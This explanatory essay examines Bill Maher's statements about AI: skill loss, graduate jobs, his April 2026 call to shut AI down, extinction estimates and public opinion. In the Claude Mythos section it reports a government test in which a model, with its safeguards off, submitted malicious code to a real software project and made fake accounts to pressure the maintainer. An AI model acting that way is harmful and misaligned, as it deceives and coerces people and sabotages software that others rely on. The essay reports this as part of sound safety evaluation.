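Adults at work can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers connected with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. The sample is small and the quiz came right after the task, so the study is limited evidence of what people learn over months on a job.

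*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) is the study closest to Maher's "lobotomy" remark and the easiest to overinterpret. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay. But people seldom remember text they didn't compose, and doing less mental work during a task is not a sign of brain damage. Only 18 participants returned for the last session, in which they swapped conditions. The researchers asked journalists not to write about "brain rot".

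All three experiments concern things that people failed to learn. Maher's joke about toast is about forgetting something they already knew, and there is less evidence for that. One of Coyne's readers, who teaches medical students, complained in the comments that students turn to Claude before they know enough to ask it the right question. Experienced doctors may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The researchers compared 1,443 procedures from before and after and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as heavier workloads, may have contributed to the drop.

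Losing a skill is harmful when people need it to notice a machine's mistakes or to manage without the machine. Few people can do long division quickly now, but that matters little because a calculator does it better. A doctor who misses growths whenever the software is down has a much more serious problem than someone who has to look up how to make toast.

### Graduates looking for work

Maher also said that "only about 35% of graduates get a job in their field of study." The nearest published figure comes from Cengage Group, an education technology company, which reported that 30% of 2025 graduates had found full-time work in their field, according to Watson's *Graduate Job Market Hits Five-Year Low as Skills Gap Widens*. The 2024 figure was 41%, so Maher's number falls between the two. Cengage surveyed nearly 2,500 people, but Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *As Skills Gap Grows, Job Market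 For College Grads Hits 5-Year Low* notes that these included hiring managers and teachers as well as graduates.

Graduates who work outside their field may still be doing very well, such as a history graduate who joins a law firm. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses a more useful measure, whether graduates' jobs require a degree at all. In the first three months of 2026, 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that didn't require one, and the group's unemployment rate was 5.7%, as Quartz (2026) reported. That is a large share, but it has only "ticked up slightly" over three years, according to an occupational analysis in the *Class of 2026* series from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions. The job site ZipRecruiter found that 77.2% of recent graduates had landed a job within three months, partly by applying more widely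 and taking other kinds of work.

These numbers don't measure how much AI is to blame. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, provides the strongest evidence that it is, using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners' textbook knowledge sooner than the skills others have learned on the job.

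EPI's *Class of 2026* report reached a different conclusion. Employers are hiring less and workers are staying in their jobs, which hurts anyone trying to get a first job. EPI doubted that AI was the cause because it found this pattern across industries, including those that employ few young graduates. The information sector, where many people expected AI to do the most damage, has lost jobs but employs only 2.3% of young graduates. A London School of Economics study from May 2026 attributed the fall in entry-level hiring to remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and train. It called remote work a "better predictor" of the fall than AI, according to IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds*.

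The findings conflict less than they seem. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations, while EPI looked at all young graduates, and a sharp fall in jobs for junior programmers could barely change the total. The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI because many of the same desk jobs are exposed to both, but the payroll study found its pattern even after excluding jobs that can be done from home. AI has probably made it harder to start out in a few occupations, on top of a weak market for nearly everyone. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Semafor that graduates in computer science, business and data analytics were struggling most, while the market was still open for nurses, therapists and civil engineers.

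This is some way from mass unemployment, which could still come later. Past hiring data can't show what employers will do with systems that improve every few months. In April 2026 Maher had asked who would pay people without work. He had reason to keep asking about jobs after Kurzweil failed to name any new ones, but his 35% figure doesn't help answer the question.

### "Fight for humans"

Maher told the graduates to "fight for humans and make sure we're not completely replaced." He said that, unlike earlier generations of activists, they would not first have to convince their elders. Coyne found the segment engaging but asked what the advice meant. He thought any serious message had "got lost in the persiflage".

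The objection is fair. A graduate alone can't do much about replacement, and she may lose a job by refusing to use AI. The chief executive of Newell Brands, a consumer products company, told Semafor that it no longer hires people who aren't "AI-proficient or AI-fluent". Her elders run the companies and hold most of the seats in Congress, so she would have to convince at least some of them. Senator Chris Murphy was on that night's panel, but nobody responds to Maher during a New Rule.

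Maher's own business offers a much clearer example of fighting for humans than anything in his speech. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, and their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. Maher was unsympathetic to parts of the strike and announced that *Real Time* would return without its writers, then changed his mind days later. Such a contract protects only people with a strong union and an employer that needs them, which many new graduates don't have.

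## The April 2026 call to shut AI down, and the response

On 17 April 2026, eleven months after joking that people could still unplug the robots, Maher called for someone to do so in a New Rule titled "P(doom)". The term is industry slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The next day he wrote on X that he had thought about delivering the segment "without any jokes, something I've never done here in 23 years", because he felt so differently about this issue from any other. LateNighter (2026) quoted the post and noted that he had kept the jokes in. One compared building a superintelligence to getting the cat high to see what happens.

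He had some reason to worry about the jokes. In *All Joking Aside* (2007), the communication researchers Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne found that people argue less with a funny message about a social issue than with a serious one, but are more likely to dismiss it as just a joke.

### The argument

Maher began by saying that if the people making AI were scared of it, it was time to shut it down and "figure out what the hell is going on". His first example was Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model that could find and fix flaws in software. He reasoned that a model that could stop a hack could also carry one out.

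BriefRead's *P(doom)*, a machine-made summary of the video, gives a rough order for the rest. Maher reviewed earlier warnings, including Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that told a reporter in 2023 that it loved him. He said the makers of these systems admit they don't know how the systems think. He complained that the public was getting very little in return, asked who would pay people once robots had their jobs, and attacked the executives in charge. He then turned to the 20% chance of extinction.

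Maher was implicitly weighing AI's danger against its benefits. He thought the danger was enormous and the benefits trivial, and he didn't trust the people in charge to compare the two.

### Frightened makers

The Elon Musk quotations Maher used are years old. In July 2017, Musk told American state governors that AI was a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that regulation would come too late if they waited for something to go wrong. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, he said he was close to the cutting edge of AI and that "it scares the hell out of me." Sam Altman's best-known warnings are also years old. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be some great companies in the meantime.

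Musk has since started one of those companies, xAI. He incorporated it in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. A person can sincerely fear a technology and still build it because he thinks it is coming anyway and his rivals would handle it worse. Such a person wants rules for everyone or a lead over the others, so his fear is weak support for a shutdown that he isn't willing to begin himself.

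Cal Newport, a computer science professor, thinks the warnings are misleading, and said in an interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that the industry should stop making them. Claiming that a product could end the world does advertise its power, but that motive can't explain everyone Maher cited. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and has no AI product to sell. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, its best model, is also better evidence of fear than a quotation, because the company gives up sales, even if it gets some publicity in exchange.

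Maher was mostly right that the makers don't understand their systems. Engineers write the training procedure, but they don't individually choose the billions of numbers it sets inside the model. Researchers can trace what some of those numbers do. According to BriefRead, Maher also said the makers can't explain why chatbots hallucinate, which is too strong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that the usual tests give a model credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores teach it to guess.

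Not knowing how something works isn't always a reason to stop using it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully understanding why the drugs make patients unconscious, because they know from long experience what the drugs do. Experience is a poorer guide to AI, since each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic said in April that Mythos "has capabilities substantially beyond those of any model we have previously trained", as quoted by TV Insider. LateNighter reported that the company considered it too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, about 40 large companies would get it to find and repair weaknesses. Maher named Apple, Amazon and J.P. Morgan and added, "you know, the good guys".

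He was right that the skill helps both attackers and defenders. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes a small working attack to prove the flaw is real. An attacker can stop there, but the defender still has to write a repair and get every customer to install it. It is therefore sensible to give defenders a head start, and reasonable to begin with large firms because so many other organisations run their software. Particle's *Bill Maher Calls for AI Shutdown, Blasts Tech Leaders* lists the banks, hospitals and power grids that Maher worried about, which are safer only once the repairs reach them.

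Tests have since supported his concern. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported that in April Mythos became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended practice network. In a July test, the later Mythos 5 had internet access and its cyber safeguards were turned off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

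Anthropic loosened its restriction within seven months. On 9 November 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into the British institute's hardest practice network in every completed run, though the model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. Anthropic's caution in April gave defenders some time, but a single company can't give them much because its rivals catch up, which is a good argument for a rule that binds every AI company.

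### "Bar tricks" and missing wages

"I thought it would have figured out cancer by now," Maher said, according to InsideHook's *Bill Maher on AI*. Instead, he said, AI could write emails and produce an obscene picture of SpongeBob with Stephen Hawking. He told viewers they were selling their humanity "for bar tricks".

Jerry Coyne objected on Why Evolution Is True that Maher gave the bots "overly short shrift" and neglected AI's productive uses. One of his readers cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Drug researchers can use these shapes to look for places where a molecule might attach. Another reader mentioned a doctor who nearly died of a rare disease before learning that an existing drug could treat it, and who now uses AI to search for other overlooked treatments.

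Later events made "bar tricks" look like a worse description of AI. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof won't treat cancer, but better hurricane forecasts can save lives now. The US National Hurricane Center had been using AI models since June 2025, ten months before Maher spoke. AFP reported in November that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, in effect giving an extra day's warning.

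The complaint also conflicts with Maher's main fear, because a machine that could only do bar tricks couldn't exterminate anyone. He might answer that AI is powerful but most people use it for silly things, which is roughly what he told graduates in June. In that case, a shutdown would also stop the serious uses, and he has to weigh that loss.

Maher's question about wages was better. He asked how people would live once robots could build other robots, and who would pay the government. He said developers had no answer except that it "just will" work out. This is unfair to Altman, who in 2021 proposed taxing large companies and land every year and sharing the proceeds among all American adults. Altman also helped fund a trial that paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. But neither is close to a working system, and no government has one ready. Employment figures so far show damage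 in only a few occupations, so there may still be time to build one.

### The "five guys"

Maher said that the people who run AI, and therefore the world, were "like five guys" who couldn't read a social cue between them. LateNighter named them as Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Hinton. Particle listed the investor Peter Thiel instead of Hinton, which makes more sense, because Hinton doesn't run an AI company and Maher was quoting him to criticize the industry. Neither list includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or anyone from China.

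TheWrap's *Bill Maher Slams Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Other Tech Leaders* reported that Maher called the five men "on the spectrum sociopaths" and said he wouldn't let them near a mixed drink. This is the poorest part of the monologue. Autism has nothing to do with sociopathy, and a socially awkward man may judge risks very well. Maher himself put Musk among the unfit and then said Musk had been "the smartest" on the subject. His real grievance is that a few executives are taking a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it, which is equally objectionable whatever the executives' personalities.

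### Where the 20% comes from

The number comes from Hinton, who told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next thirty years at 10% to 20%. Maher gave the range, according to BriefRead, but based his argument on the 20% figure.

Hinton based his figure on judgement rather than a model or data set. He said people had never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves, and he knew of very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, such as a baby controlling its mother. In 2024 he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he quoted a lower one to account for experts who worry less. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, puts the risk below that of an asteroid wiping people out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose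 median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording.

Maher asked whether 20% wasn't about the odds of Trump beating Hillary Clinton in 2016. That was close to the forecasts, as the *New York Times* gave Trump 15% and FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%. The comparison shows that unlikely things happen, but those forecasters could check their methods against polls and earlier elections, and no comparable record exists for superintelligence. Hinton's figure is best understood as a measure of how worried one very well-informed man is. It should still count for a lot, since even a 1% chance of extinction would justify great expense to reduce it.

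BriefRead reports that Maher ended by comparing AI to a "psycho mom" who drives her children into a lake. He was probably answering Hinton, who had suggested in August 2025 that developers try to give AI something like a maternal instinct. Maher doubted the idea because, he said, AI programs "can only calculate" and have no conscience. He offered the nuclear war games as proof, although the best-known of those had no human players to compare with the machines.

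### What a shutdown would require

A large risk justifies a shutdown only if the shutdown would reduce it, and Maher did not address whether it would. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the danger might only move to China. If everyone stopped for a year and then resumed as before, the pause would only delay the danger by a year.

He also didn't define "the whole thing", which taken literally would include the hurricane forecasts. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had been more precise the previous October, when he called for a halt to superintelligence until developers could meet safety standards. According to TheWrap, he asked why they couldn't build one AI tool for curing diseases and another for national security, instead of "one big product that does everything". The idea is attractive, but it would mean giving up the general-purpose models behind much of the recent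 progress. Companies like those models because one expensive training run produces something they can sell to programmers, scientists and banks.

Most proposals for a halt therefore limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. Governments could enforce this at first. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder with time, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer chips. Nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded. China would have to accept the same limits and inspectors. Someone would also have to decide when it was safe to start again, because "until we can figure out" what is happening does not specify how long the halt would last.

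People who have thought hard about this disagree partly because they expect different things to happen. Patel (2026) introduces a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will rapidly improve until it is better than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. They also disagree about how well such systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem "pretty nice". But both think the world needs a plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if a treaty will be necessary.

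A line on the page sums up a common objection to stopping early: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On this view, a halt uses up political support before the danger is obvious and leaves companies resentful and with more chips. Supporters of an early halt answer that by the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to stop. Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann (2026) interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, thinks the doomers are mistaken to begin with. Someone who agrees with him would see only harm in a shutdown.

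These people could still agree on measures short of the shutdown Maher asked for. A government can't shut AI down, now or in an emergency five years from now, if it doesn't know where the chips are. Registering large data centres, agreeing on inspections and testing models before release would be worth doing whether the risk is 5% or 20%, and would cost far less than a shutdown.

### Kudrow, Vance and Roose

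About two weeks later, Maher talked to the actor Lisa Kudrow on Club Random. In the latest season of her series *The Comeback*, her character stars in a sitcom written by AI. TheWrap's *Bill Maher Explains His Fears Surrounding AI* quotes him as telling her that AI was "more dire than anything", including Trump and nuclear weapons.

Kudrow agreed that people had built something they didn't understand well enough to control, but she argued for keeping AI as a tool under human supervision. Her position is more practical than Maher's, and many people who work with AI would ask for the same thing. Supervision becomes difficult when the tool works much faster than its supervisor. An editor can check one AI-written script, but a person who has to approve thousands of AI decisions a day will soon approve them without looking. The companies selling these systems also advertise how long they can work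 alone.

Maher predicted that AI would cure him of some terrible disease in a few years, and that the next year robots would "nuke the world" because they had calculated that people were the problem. He was joking, at least about the timetable. But he had dropped the claim that AI offers only bar tricks, and his position is stronger without it, because if AI can cure a disease that would have killed him, it is powerful enough to be worth fearing.

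On 26 June Maher interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who could do far more about AI than Kudrow could. Mediaite's *Bill Maher Confronts JD Vance Over Trump Iran Deal* covers their exchange on Iran, and the Washington Examiner's *Bill Maher says ‘yes’ he could see himself voting for Vance* (2026) mentions the 2020 election and Trump's hold on the Republican Party. Neither outlet reported that Maher pressed Vance on AI.

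Kevin Roose, the interview guest on 18 September, was the reporter Sydney had declared its love to. His new book, *The AGI Chronicles*, is about the race to build superintelligence. He sounds much like Maher on the subject. In CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, he said, "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths."

### Maher's influence on public opinion

The April monologue got plenty of attention from the entertainment press, which mostly repeated its best lines. InsideHook's reviewer said the segment cut deeper than some of Maher's other critiques of technology. TheWrap, TV Insider and LateNighter carried no reply from the companies he had attacked. Coyne, in a short post, was one of the few who disagreed with him about AI itself.

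Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In April 2023, the month of Maher's interview with Musk, 46% told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. The two questions differ, so the gap isn't an exact measure of change, but it is large enough to suggest that fear has grown.

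Judging by the timing, Maher contributed little to the rise in public concern about AI. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for years whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT, when Maher had barely discussed AI.

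The polls of autumn 2026 came at least five months after Maher's monologue, and by then people had many other reasons to be afraid of AI. In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* featured a former Anthropic researcher who believed that out-of-control AI development could kill everyone. In October, the radio programme Here & Now said in WKNO's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) that the world seemed to be "waking up" to such warnings over the past month or so.

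His audience is also a small share of the country. The higher-rated episodes of 2024 drew 0.8 million viewers on HBO, about 0.3% of American adults. Even if one episode had changed all their minds, a national poll with a three-point margin of error couldn't have detected it. Clips reach more people, but view counts don't show who was persuaded or who already agreed.

No known study isolates Maher's effect on opinions about AI. A proper one would randomly assign people to watch either the monologue or something else, then question both groups immediately afterwards and again some weeks later. Without random assignment, a survey showing that his viewers fear AI more than other people do could mean that people already worried about AI like his show.

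Maher may have more effect on how much people care about AI than on what they think of it. Most Americans already say AI is moving too fast, but they can believe that and still vote on prices or immigration. Maher's own politics are an example. In July, three months after calling for a shutdown, he told ABC News that he could see himself voting for Vance in 2028. The Washington Examiner reported that his reason was the Democratic Party's move to the left.
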